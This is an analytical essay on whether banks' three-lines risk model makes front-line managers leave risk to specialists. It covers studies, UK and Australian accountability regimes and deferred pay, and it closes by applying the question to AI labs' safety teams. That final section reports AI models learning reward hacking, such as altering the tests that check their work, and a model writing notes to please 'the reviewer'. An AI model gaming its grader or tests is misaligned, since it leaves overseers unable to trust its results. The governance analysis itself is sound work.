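A fair test of the model requires someone to judge, before any loss occurs, how well each bank applies it. Otherwise a defender of the model can look back at any bank that failed and find that it applied the model half-heartedly.

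Cymek found that people did not loaf on a shared task if they expected individual feedback. This gives the defenders some support on the last row, though her participants were not also trying to sell deals. ANZ is now trying something like the third change, but a regulator is watching and extra capital is at stake, so it would be hard to credit any improvement to clearer ownership alone.

### The case for the defence

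FMSB's members are firms that use the three lines in wholesale markets. The summary of its paper *The 3 Lines Model* (2023) calls the model "a force for good" for directing attention to checks and balances, but concedes that it has "contributed to difficulties", including disputed accountabilities, excessive duplication and siloed knowledge. This admission is significant because FMSB wants to keep the model, yet assigns it some of the blame.

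FMSB does not settle whether the model's design or its application is the bigger problem. It says that firms made "earnest attempts" to improve both but that problems large and small continued. It also notes that regulators do not typically name the model as a root cause in enforcement cases. This is weak evidence that the design is sound, because regulators bring such cases to punish firms for breaking rules and have little reason to assess a model that many of them recommended.

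FMSB advises firms to use the model as a "lens" for examining how they manage risk. It thinks firms have come to treat the three lines as a separate structure, and so argue about who owns it instead of asking whether it prevents problems. The advice is sensible, but it makes the model very hard to test, because if the three lines are only a way of looking at a bank, nobody can attribute the bank's failures or successes to them.

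A bolder defence comes from Oliver Wyman, the consultancy that later reviewed ANZ's trading business. In 2015 its consultants Daisley, McGuire and colleagues, in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, argued that the model's principles were sound and that firms got poor results because they had adopted it half-heartedly. Clients said they used the three lines, but few senior managers would rely on them when their own livelihoods were at stake. The consultants called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They listed five signs of sham adoption:

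- staff disagree about who plays which role;
- nobody has turned the model into job descriptions or procedures;
- the firm avoids deciding the hard cases;
- the risk department has not changed in years;
- important tasks belong to nobody.

Daisley and colleagues offer no figures on whether firms with these signs lose more money. They rely on Oliver Wyman's experience with clients, and the consultancy sells advice on applying frameworks like this one, so blaming poor application rather than the model suits its business. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with managers losing faith in the model because it had failed. Daisley and colleagues say adoption is often weak because the business, risk and audit cannot agree on who should do what and who owns each risk. If dividing the work among three groups regularly produces that disagreement, a critic can fairly call it a fault in the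 design. Still, a researcher could look for the five signs before a loss, which makes the claim more testable than most in this debate.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards scorned the model in 2013, but it wanted to protect the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit better rather than abolish the specialists. It evidently thought these jobs worth doing, so its position is closer to the defenders' than its language suggests. But its remedy is meant to help specialists who are too weak to challenge the business, and does nothing directly about managers who rely on them. If managers take less care as the specialists improve, as Helen did, the remedy could even backfire unless the specialists become very good.

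Defenders of the model have more recently turned to how the second and third lines work together. A report announced in the Internal Audit Foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026), and issued jointly with an advisory firm and a supplier of audit software, recommends closer collaboration between audit and risk staff, provided that audit keeps its independence. This could cut duplication, but it would not alone give a first-line manager such as the head of consumer lending any more reason to think about fraud.

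### Stronger risk functions at American banks

The stronger claim, that separate risk functions make a firm less safe, is easier to compare with data than the dispute over design. The best-known study found that banks with powerful risk functions did better than banks with weak ones, which is the opposite of what one might expect if the claim were generally true.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From the banks' public filings for 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength of risk management out of six features:

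- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

They combined the six features using a statistical method that gives most weight to those that tend to occur together. By this measure, risk functions grew much stronger over the period. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008.

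Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The sample average was 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary gap between banks, had tail risk 5.4% lower the following year, or about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, tail risk was 13.2% lower, or about 4.1%.

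The estimated effects were larger during the financial crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, a smaller share of bad loans, and a return on assets 89% above the sample's average for those years. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about the size of these effects, which come from simple comparisons between banks. The link between a higher score and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities was no longer statistically significant when they controlled more flexibly for bank size.

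### Did strong risk functions cause the lower risk?

A cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and pay its chief risk officer well, even if the officer makes no difference. Or a bank might build a strong risk function because it plans to take more risk and so needs one. This would hide any benefit of strong risk functions, because they would be more common at risky banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks hit hardest by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade and did not improve them any faster. If banks built risk functions to match their risks, these banks should have strengthened theirs the most after the crisis. The finding suggests that some banks have a lasting taste for risk that also makes them neglect risk management, which makes it harder to credit the risk function itself for lower risk.

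Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for a constant taste for risk, but not for one that changes, as when a new chief executive sells the riskiest assets and promotes the chief risk officer in the same year. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, since those banks' decisions should not reflect a change in this bank's taste for risk. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower tail risk. So did banks with a higher actual index in a further test that controlled for each bank's own tail risk in the previous two years.

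The prediction method has a weakness. Ellul and Yerramilli think the index rose around 2000 partly because a 1999 law relaxed restrictions on what American banks could do. If that law also led banks of a similar size into similar new businesses, it could have changed their risk independently of risk officers. They conclude that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain the whole association, but that the two are very difficult to separate.

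It is also unclear which of the six features matters. When the researchers replaced the index with separate measures of the chief risk officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, neither was significantly associated with tail risk within the same bank over time.

### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, America's main legislative response to the crisis, created something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that already complied with those that had to change, before and after the Act. It also compares banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be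 much alike except for the legal duty.

The researchers found no effect of risk committees, and weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes 120 versions of the tests, run with data extended to 2018. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, so the 3% is not evidence of a benefit. The 14% may indicate harm, but many of the tests use the same banks and overlapping measures, so they provide much less evidence than 120 independent tests would. The researchers also could not use the threshold method for chief risk officers, because too few banks were close to $50 billion.

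These results conflict less with Ellul and Yerramilli's than they appear to, because this study measured whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while theirs measured how powerful risk officers were. Ellul and Yerramilli would also count a chief credit officer with bank-wide duties as a chief risk officer, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title. A bank that the Act forced to appoint a chief risk officer may therefore have had a capable credit department for years. The study is good evidence that requiring the post and the committee did little to reduce risk, but poor evidence about what would happen if a bank had no risk specialists.

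Defenders and critics of the model can both use this result, but the critics have the stronger argument about what regulators should recommend. Defenders will say that banks forced to appoint somebody would naturally do so half-heartedly. Critics can answer that many banks have such structures because they were forced to, and that regulators can require banks to create a post but cannot make them enthusiastic about it.

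Other studies have also given mixed results. Balasubramanyan and colleagues review earlier work, including one study which found that banks did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported directly to the board, but that having a risk committee made no difference. Another concluded that committees formed voluntarily before the crisis were largely symbolic. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues likewise found, as they had predicted, that setting up a board risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average. But *Risk governance*, a later study of American bank holding companies, reports better performance at banks whose boards adopted formal risk appetite practices. A risk function's work and reporting line seem to matter more than its name, which fits Ellul and Yerramilli's findings fairly well.

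Lower risk is not always the aim. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that a bank with a new committee watching may decide it had been taking too little risk. The committee would then have done its job even though measured risk went up.

### Risk officers who favoured risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control*, by the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), is the bank study that comes closest to testing whether managers relax. Around 2000, regulators brought in policies to control risk-taking and many banks appointed chief risk officers, yet their holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply. The sociologists linked the two developments and offered two explanations.

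One explanation is that the new officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped them get it. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell explained that the officers came to believe the bank's margin for error did not serve shareholders, and used derivatives to bring risk to the edge of what was allowed. The other explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something less good afterwards. After appointing someone to oversee risk, other managers may have become less careful themselves.

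Moral licensing would support the weaker claim, as it would mean the first line was taking less care because of the second line. If the first explanation is right, the specialists made the bank riskier themselves, and the managers may not have changed. One would expect a rise in derivatives in either case. Such a rise is also an uncertain sign of danger, because banks use derivatives to reduce risks as well as to take them. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with strong risk functions traded more derivatives but had lower tail risk.

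### Audited and unaudited units

Evidence on the third line is more favourable. In *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020) compared internally audited business units with similar unaudited units in the same company. This is a good design because anything that affected the whole company, such as a recession or a new chief executive, would affect both groups. The heads of the audited units reported greater falls in risk and improvements in performance. The reductions in risk were larger at companies that had put their audit department through a quality review and used the department to train future managers.

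Carcello and colleagues relied on managers' own ratings of risk, so their result is compatible with both a real improvement and complacency. A manager who has just passed an audit may feel safer without being safer, and critics of the three lines complain of this kind of false reassurance. If the head of lending believes that her fraud risk has fallen because the auditors came, she may check less next year.

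Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, used an outcome that does not depend on a manager's sense of safety. Companies with better internal audit were less likely to have management misconduct, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, audit committee and external auditors. Company honesty may explain some of this link, since an honest company may both pay for good auditors and have honest managers. Still, the two studies together make it unlikely that internal audit generally does harm.

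### Safer banks with less careful managers

None of this research tests the three lines model as a whole. Ellul and Yerramilli's index covers the second line and the board, but not internal audit or whether business managers own their risks. Carcello and colleagues studied the third line, but even their unaudited units belonged to companies with internal auditors who might audit them the following year. Testing the whole model would require comparable firms that divide the work differently, and these are hard to find among large banks.

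Share prices are also a crude measure of the risks that managers seem to abdicate most often. Weak ownership of non-financial risk, as at ANZ, could last for years without affecting a bank's share price on its worst days.

Even a perfect measure of the bank's risk would not settle the weaker claim, because it would reflect the combined work of both lines. In another invented example, three banks each face 100 fraudsters.

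| Bank | Lending team stops | Risk department catches | Fraudsters who get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak risk department | 70 | 10 of the other 30 | 20 |
| B, strong department that finds more frauds itself | 60 | 30 of the other 40 | 10 |
| C, strong department that makes managers check | 85 | 5 of the other 15 | 10 |

A researcher who sees only the last column will correctly conclude that strong risk departments halve fraud, but will not see that managers at bank B are less careful than those at bank A, while managers at bank C are more careful. We would expect Ellul and Yerramilli's result whether most strong banks were like B or like C.

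The comparison also does not show how any of the three banks would have done without a risk department. Suppose bank A's lending team would have stopped 85 fraudsters on its own. Its weak risk department then does harm, because 20 fraudsters get through instead of 15, although strengthening the department would still help. So the finding that strong risk functions beat weak ones is evidence against the claim that specialists always make a bank less safe, but not against the claim that mediocre specialists do.

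A researcher could tell bank B from bank C only by counting the frauds in the lending team's applications before the risk department saw them, and checking whether the number rose or fell as the department grew stronger. The public filings behind the index do not contain that number. A bank could work it out from its own records if it logged every application its risk department sent back and every fraud that later came to light.

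## Making the first line answerable

A bank that wants careful managers as well as a strong risk department can change the consequences for managers who neglect their risks. Since the financial crisis, regulators in several countries have pushed banks to do this. Their rules keep the separate functions but make named executives answerable for each part of the business, expose them to penalties and put some of their pay at risk.

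### Named managers in the UK

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed a regime for "Senior Persons", aimed at executives who had pleaded ignorance or hidden behind collective decisions. The Commission argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

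For senior managers, it works like this:

1. The bank writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. It must also allocate a list of duties that the regulators prescribe, such as responsibility for outsourcing.
2. The bank checks that the person is fit for the job, and a regulator approves the appointment.
3. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator identifies the senior manager responsible for that activity.
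4. The regulator can penalise that manager if it shows that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have been expected to take.

The last two steps are called the duty of responsibility. The Commission had wanted managers to have to prove that they acted properly. Parliament passed this requirement but replaced it before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove its case.

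The statements of responsibilities address the critics' second premise, that managers are unsure who owns a risk or think the specialists do. The duty of responsibility is better suited to Helen, who knows the risk on her loans is hers but loses little by neglecting it. However, it applies only when the bank has broken a rule. A bank can lose £2 million to fraudsters without breaking one, and it would then be up to the bank to hold the manager to account.

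The named person may also be more senior than the manager who made the decision. The PRA has a senior role for heads of key business areas, but its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that the area must have at least £10 billion in assets or bring in more than 20% of the firm's revenue. Only 104 people held the role in 2020, when there were about 7,850 senior functions. If the head of consumer lending ran a smaller unit, the bank might name her under the FCA's catch-all role for executives with overall responsibility for an area. Otherwise she would probably fall under the certification part of the regime, in which the bank itself confirms each year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

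Chief risk officers and heads of internal audit are also senior managers under the regime. These specialists therefore have a personal reason to catch what the business misses, which bears on the critics' fourth premise, that specialists don't make up for lost care.

### Australia and the United States

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime for the largest banks in 2018. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and began covering insurers and pension trustees a year later. As in the UK, firms must identify the executives accountable for each part of the business, and those executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures. Larger firms also give the regulators a written statement of each executive's duties.

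The Australian rules tie accountability to pay more tightly than the British ones. A firm must generally defer at least 40% of an accountable executive's variable pay for four years, and its pay policy must require it to reduce variable pay in proportion to any failure by the executive to meet her accountability obligations. An executive who neglects a risk should therefore lose money even if the regulator never takes her to court.

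A bank can comply carefully with each written statement and still overlook a risk that lies between them, as apparently happened with Alliance Bank's technology at Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, so the map matters as much as the individual documents.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, took a different approach in its heightened standards of 2014. These guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and they define the first line by what it does. A "front line unit" is a part of the bank that is accountable for a risk and also does at least one of the following:

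- tries to earn revenue or cut costs;
- provides operational support for delivering products to customers;
- provides technology services to other units.

Front line units must assess their material risks continually, set written policies that include risk limits, and keep enough skilled staff to follow them. They must also run pay and performance schemes that support these duties. The guidelines make them accountable to the chief executive and the board for all the risks of their activities.

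Counting technology teams as front line stops a bank from treating them as neutral helpers who own no risk. But it would not settle whether lending or technology should have had the app loan's identity check retested after a software update, because both would be front line units. The guidelines do more to counter the belief that risk belongs to the risk department than to resolve confusion within the first line. They are also enforced through the bank, which may have to submit a plan for correcting its failings, whereas the UK regulators can take action against the manager.

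In December 2025 the Comptroller's office proposed raising the threshold for the guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would exempt all but the largest American banks.

### Pay that a bank can take back

Deferred pay is aimed at the critics' third premise, that managers take less care. The bank holds back part of a manager's bonus for several years. If a failure emerges, the bank can cancel some of the unpaid amount (malus) or reclaim money it has already paid (clawback). This could also work on Tom if he ignored stolen identities because of his bonus, and not because the bank had a risk department.

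Suppose that by skipping identity checks Tom would add £10,000 to his bonus and raise the chance of a serious fraud loss by 10 percentage points. The bank has deferred £150,000 of his past bonuses. If he would certainly forfeit all of it after such a loss, skipping the checks costs him an expected £15,000, and it isn't worth it. More generally, let *D* be the deferred amount and *q* the chance that the bank really takes it away after a loss. Tom has a financial reason to keep checking when

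0.10 × *q* × *D* > £10,000.

With £150,000 at stake, *q* must be more than two-thirds. If the bank enforces the rule only half the time, the expected cost falls to £7,500 and the checks no longer pay. A bank reluctant to punish its best sellers would have to defer much more to have the same effect.

The PRA counted nearly 400 material risk events between 2014 and 2018 for which UK banks had cut a responsible person's variable pay. But the data did not confirm that the Senior Managers Regime had led to more or larger cuts, and the PRA's rules on deferring pay predate the regime. Firms generally assessed senior managers' responsibilities on a scorecard alongside other objectives. If risk counts for a tenth of such a scorecard, a manager who fails completely on risk but excels at sales might lose only a tenth of her bonus.

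Reclaiming pay after a loss also does little about the flaws that the risk department catches. If the bank doubled the share of losses that Helen's unit bears, the catch rate at which she stops checking would rise from 50% to 75%, but she would still stop if the department caught more than that.

### Have managers become more careful?

In early 2020 the PRA surveyed 140 firms about the regime, and 120 replied. Among those who answered the question, 94% of senior managers and 96% of the departments that administered the regime said it had improved behaviour in the industry. Asked about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, 83% of the senior managers reported an improvement and 14% reported no change.

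The senior managers who replied were responsible for implementing the regime at their firms, so they and the departments administering it were reporting to their own regulator on a programme they ran. The PRA acknowledged the problem and urged some caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the firms surveyed were less than 10% of the 1,500 that the PRA regulates. This matters less because the PRA chose a balanced sample and most of the firms replied. A survey of all 1,500 would have the same self-reporting problem if it went to the same kind of respondent.

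Bank employees have less reason to flatter the regulator. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks them each year whether their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The PRA reports that 58% agreed in 2016 and 66% in 2019. This is encouraging, but the mix of employees in the survey changed as more joined, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime. The PRA could not compare the UK with many other countries, because few had several years' experience of a similar regime.

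Enforcement figures don't settle the question. Between January 2016 and late 2020 the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it had brought mostly concerned breaches of older standards. Over about four and a half years, firms told it of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, a number the PRA thought modest. The numbers may be low because managers feared a penalty and behaved well, or because firms were slow to discipline or report them.

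The PRA says it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. When it writes to a bank about a problem, it increasingly asks which senior manager will fix it. In 2019, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold people to account. Firms also reported better handovers between senior staff, which should make it less likely that a risk will be left without an owner when somebody leaves.

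This is reasonable evidence that the regime has clarified who answers for what at the top of a bank. There is much less evidence about whether it has made business units more careful, because the PRA's evaluation did not measure how many flaws their proposals contained before the risk department saw them.

### The UK rules at the end of 2026

The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. After a consultation, it announced in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that it would remove much of the detail from statute and let the regulators decide what to require. A first set of rule changes needed no new law, and most took effect on 24 April 2026 (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026).

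The regulators published proposals for the second, larger set of changes on 22 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), comments are due by 22 January 2027 and final rules by 30 June, with implementation about six months later. Some of the changes depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which was still before Parliament in November.

| Part of the regime | Proposed change |
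|---|---|
| Duty of responsibility | Stays |
| Statements of responsibilities | Firms keep them up to date internally but stop sending revisions to the regulators |
| Prior approval of senior managers | Chairs of board committees, the head of internal audit and some others need only notification |
| FCA's catch-all role for other executives | Abolished, with its responsibilities passing to other senior managers |
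| Annual certification of staff below senior managers | Abolished |

Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports an FCA estimate that annual compliance costs of £434.5 million would fall by about 53%. Ending certification accounts for £133 million of the saving. Losing certification may matter little, since several respondents told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) notes that firms would still have to employ competent staff and that the PRA would still require integrity checks.

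Most of the roles moving to notification involve oversight, so this change has little to do with the managers who run the business, although lawyers warn in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that it could let unsuitable people through. Ending the catch-all role affects those managers more. If the head of consumer lending holds it, her responsibilities will have to pass to another senior manager, perhaps the chief executive, who knows much less about identity checks. Some respondents had warned the Treasury that cutting too many senior roles could create gaps in accountability or overload the remaining managers. Overload was part of the problem with the co-heads of Prime Services at Credit Suisse.

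### Caution, paperwork and empty chairs

Personal liability may make managers careful about the wrong things. In the PRA's survey, half the firms thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some said this was partly because they were unsure what they needed to document. Greater caution may be reasonable in an industry that had recently needed public rescues, but it is a fault if a manager turns down a good loan because she could never be blamed for refusing it.

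Documentation can be useful too. When Amira writes down why she accepted the cost of a live video check, she has to think about the decision, and her successor can find out what she assumed. A file she assembles afterward to prove that she held enough meetings does neither, though a regulator who arrives three years later may find it more impressive.

Managers may also pass decisions to somebody else. In the survey, 93% of firms said that people were making decisions at the right level of seniority, and the rest said that people tended to push them too high. The published results don't show whether managers push decisions sideways to risk staff, which is the form of defensiveness that matters most here.

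There is only weak evidence that people avoid the named roles. Most firms (83%) said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few struggled to recruit heads of operations and chief risk officers, and a few thought people had become less willing to be non-executive directors. In 2025 several firms told the Treasury that the UK's accountability rules deterred candidates from abroad, especially Americans. These firms were responding to a consultation on lighter rules, so they had a reason to stress the drawbacks, and they also complained about slow approvals and deferred pay. Avoidance could help if the people who decline never meant to look after the risk, but it does harm if capable candidates withdraw because they can't control what they would answer for.

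### When a sign-off becomes a shield

Under the duty of responsibility, asking risk staff for advice may well be one of the reasonable steps a manager should take, so their approval will often help her defence. This gives her a reason to seek approval even when she doesn't need advice. She might send them every minor change, or press them to write "approved" on a paper they have only skimmed.

The habit of collecting signatures is older than the regime, as Power and colleagues found at one insurer. Personal liability could strengthen it by making each signature more valuable.

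The protection an approval gives should depend on what the risk staff knew. Suppose fraud on the app loan leads to a breach of the rules, and the head of lending presents the risk department's approval.

| What happened before the breach | How far the approval should help her |
|---|---|
| She described the weakness in the identity check, asked whether it was acceptable and had good reason to trust the answer | Considerably, though she still has to explain her own decision |
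| She left out a supplier's warning that the check was unreliable | Not at all, because the risk staff approved something they didn't understand |
| They approved the design, and she later allowed a software update without a retest | Very little, because the approval did not cover the update |
| They approved it on condition that she added a live video, and she didn't | It counts against her, because she knew what was missing |

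A British penalty supports this view. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The supplier was not a second line, but the principle that a manager needs good grounds for relying on another party's word seems to apply there too.

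The October 2026 proposals could make this harder to judge. According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), the FCA would let firms rely more on delegation, layers of management and reporting structures to demonstrate accountability. This is sensible for a chief executive who has taken over responsibilities from the catch-all role and can't inspect every loan. But Credit Suisse had plenty of committees and approvals, and the change would make their existence more useful as evidence of accountability.

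A bank's own pay decisions may shield Tom more than the law does. Suppose the bank never cuts his deferred bonus over a loan that the risk department approved, and the department approves half of the loans that later go badly wrong. Then *q* is at most one half, and Tom has no financial reason to keep checking, even though his bonus is deferred.

If managers were liable for every loss, whatever steps they took, they could not use a signature from the risk department as a defence, and they would ask for advice only when they expected it to prevent a loss. But they would also be liable for bad luck and other people's mistakes, and the best candidates could reasonably refuse the job. The reasonable steps standard avoids this unfairness but gives managers a reason to collect evidence that they acted reasonably.

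Naming the chief risk officer as well as the head of lending can make the problem worse. She too must show that she took reasonable steps, so she may ask the head of lending to certify in writing that the fraud assessment is complete, while the head of lending asks her to approve it. After a loss, each can produce the other's signature, so their clear statements of responsibilities do little to settle who should answer for it.

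A bank can weaken these exchanges by changing the order and wording of the documents. The head of lending would first record the fraud risk she is accepting and her reasons. The risk department would then state what it examined, what it accepted without checking and whether it objects, but it would not approve the loan. She and any later investigator could still use its opinion, but the only decision on file would be hers. This works only where risk staff have no veto, because a veto would give them a share in the decision and make the record false.

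## Whether AI research teams leave safety to central safety staff

Companies that train large AI models divide safety work much as banks divide risk management. Research and product teams build the models. Central safety staff, who work outside those teams, study how to make models behave well, test them for dangerous abilities and advise on whether to release them. If researchers assume these specialists will deal with any danger, the company could have the same problem as a bank whose head of lending leaves fraud to the risk department.

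### A risk that both sides can disclaim

Schuett favours the three lines model and in 2022 proposed applying it to AI companies. He did not accuse researchers of leaving safety to central staff, but he noted that it is not always clear who is responsible for managing AI risk. Some of his other remarks suggest how that responsibility could get lost.

He puts the lowest level of responsibility for risk at laboratories such as OpenAI on research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects. Middle managers are above them, and an executive such as the chief scientist is at the top. He advises against splitting this top responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it.

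Safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could take on second-line work, but Schuett says that they "rarely consider themselves as being responsible for risk management", and he thinks companies should generally avoid giving them that role. A research lead may therefore believe that the safety team is managing the risk from her project, while the safety team believes that the risk is hers and that its own job is to study risks or give advice. This is abdication if the company's documents name the research lead as the risk's owner, and blurred accountability if they name nobody.

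This argument depends on a four-year-old claim for which Schuett cites no evidence. His warning about diffusion of responsibility also covers only big technology companies. Most of them already had a risk department that could take on AI risk, so he thought a new team for it could spread responsibility too thinly. Smaller laboratories usually had no such department, and he was content for them to create one. He counted OpenAI among the smaller laboratories, but it has since grown a great deal and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is harder to say which advice now applies to it.

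Former OpenAI employees who complained about safety have mostly criticised the company's priorities and pace, not research teams leaving safety to central staff. When Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in 2024, he objected that products had come before safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). David Robinson, who resigned in 2026, had helped draft OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed a culture of sprinting from one launch to the next (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

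These complaints resemble the one about bankers' bonuses more than abdication, because a researcher hurrying to meet a launch date may know that a risk is hers. Robinson's remedy also conflicts with the arguments of the three lines' critics. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy". Sagan's warning about extra guards at nuclear sites applies to this proposal, since each layer could come to rely on the others.

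Interviews with people who build AI systems support the worry more directly. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, David Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often did not think they had the responsibility or the power to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines. They believed some of this work belonged to people before or after them in the chain of people who build a system. This is good evidence that engineers can see safety as someone else's job. However, they often meant a supplier or a later user of the software, and engineers can pass risks along such a chain even in a company with no safety team.

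In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on. Their position resembles the low status of risk staff at banks before the financial crisis. The findings are more relevant to whether specialists can make up for careless colleagues than to whether specialists cause that carelessness.

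Neither study was about research leads at the companies that train the most capable models. A good start would be to apply the test used earlier for the app loan and ask a research lead, her manager and a few of the safety staff the same question: who would be accountable if her model did harm?

### What a research team can hand over

"Safety" covers several jobs at an AI company, and a research team can reasonably leave some of them to specialists. Anthropic says one of its teams develops methods and data for training its Claude models to be honest and harmless, and also tests whether they are. It says its Safeguards team works with outside experts to test how models handle sensitive policy topics, while research teams study possible future dangers such as AI that does AI research by itself. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders assesses models and their safeguards and makes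 recommendations to the company's leadership.

Suppose a research lead called Priya is training a model to write and repair software. She gives it thousands of practice tasks and rewards it for each one it completes. The model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, for example by altering the test that checks its work.

| Job of the safety staff | What Priya can leave to them | What she still has to do |
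|---|---|---|
| Inventing safety methods | Looking for better ways to train models not to cheat | Decide whether to use a method in her own training run, and make sure her tasks don't reward cheating |
| Testing models | Designing and running the tests | Tell the testers what she saw during training, and decide what to change if the model fails |
| Approving or blocking release | The final decision, if the company gives it to them | Judge whether the model is fit to submit, and stop her own run if it becomes dangerous |

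Leaving safety methods to specialists is an ordinary division of labour, because it would be wasteful for every research lead to invent her own. But the specialists can't do everything, because Priya's team builds part of the risk into the model each time it writes a bad task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks which models can cheat on, or can only complete by cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. If Priya knows that her tasks have this fault and leaves them in because the alignment team is working on cheating, she has abdicated ownership of that risk.

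The inventors also fit awkwardly in the second line. Researchers who write the training data that makes Claude honest are building the product, much as the bank's technology team builds the identity check. If they then test Claude for honesty, they are checking their own work, which the IIA's rule about auditors is meant to prevent. A company could have other people do the testing, but they would still need help from the inventors, who know best how the method might fail.

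Testing also depends on the research team, because it sees the model first. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that a new model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to produce whatever would please its grader, and discarded three days of training. A tester who saw only the finished model might have found the behaviour much later, or missed it.

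Moral hazard is most likely in the third job. If safety staff can block a release, Priya may submit doubtful models, as Helen submits doubtful loans, and leave them to work out which are safe. If safety staff can only recommend, the company's leaders decide, and Priya has less of an excuse to treat a lack of objection from safety staff as permission.

A check before release can also come too late. A model can do harm while the company is still testing it, whereas a bank can't lose money to fraudsters on a new loan until customers can apply for it. The model mainly responsible for OpenAI's most serious known accident, in July 2026, was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Someone needed to manage that risk long before any decision about release would have arisen.

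### Moving safety staff into research

A company that thinks its researchers have become detached from safety might move its safety staff into the research teams. OpenAI has gone furthest in this direction among publicly known reorganisations. It dissolved two of its central teams in 2024. One was the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to safely build AI smarter than humans and reportedly never received all the computing power it had been promised. The other was the AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, said when he resigned that OpenAI was not ready for the technology it was trying to build, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

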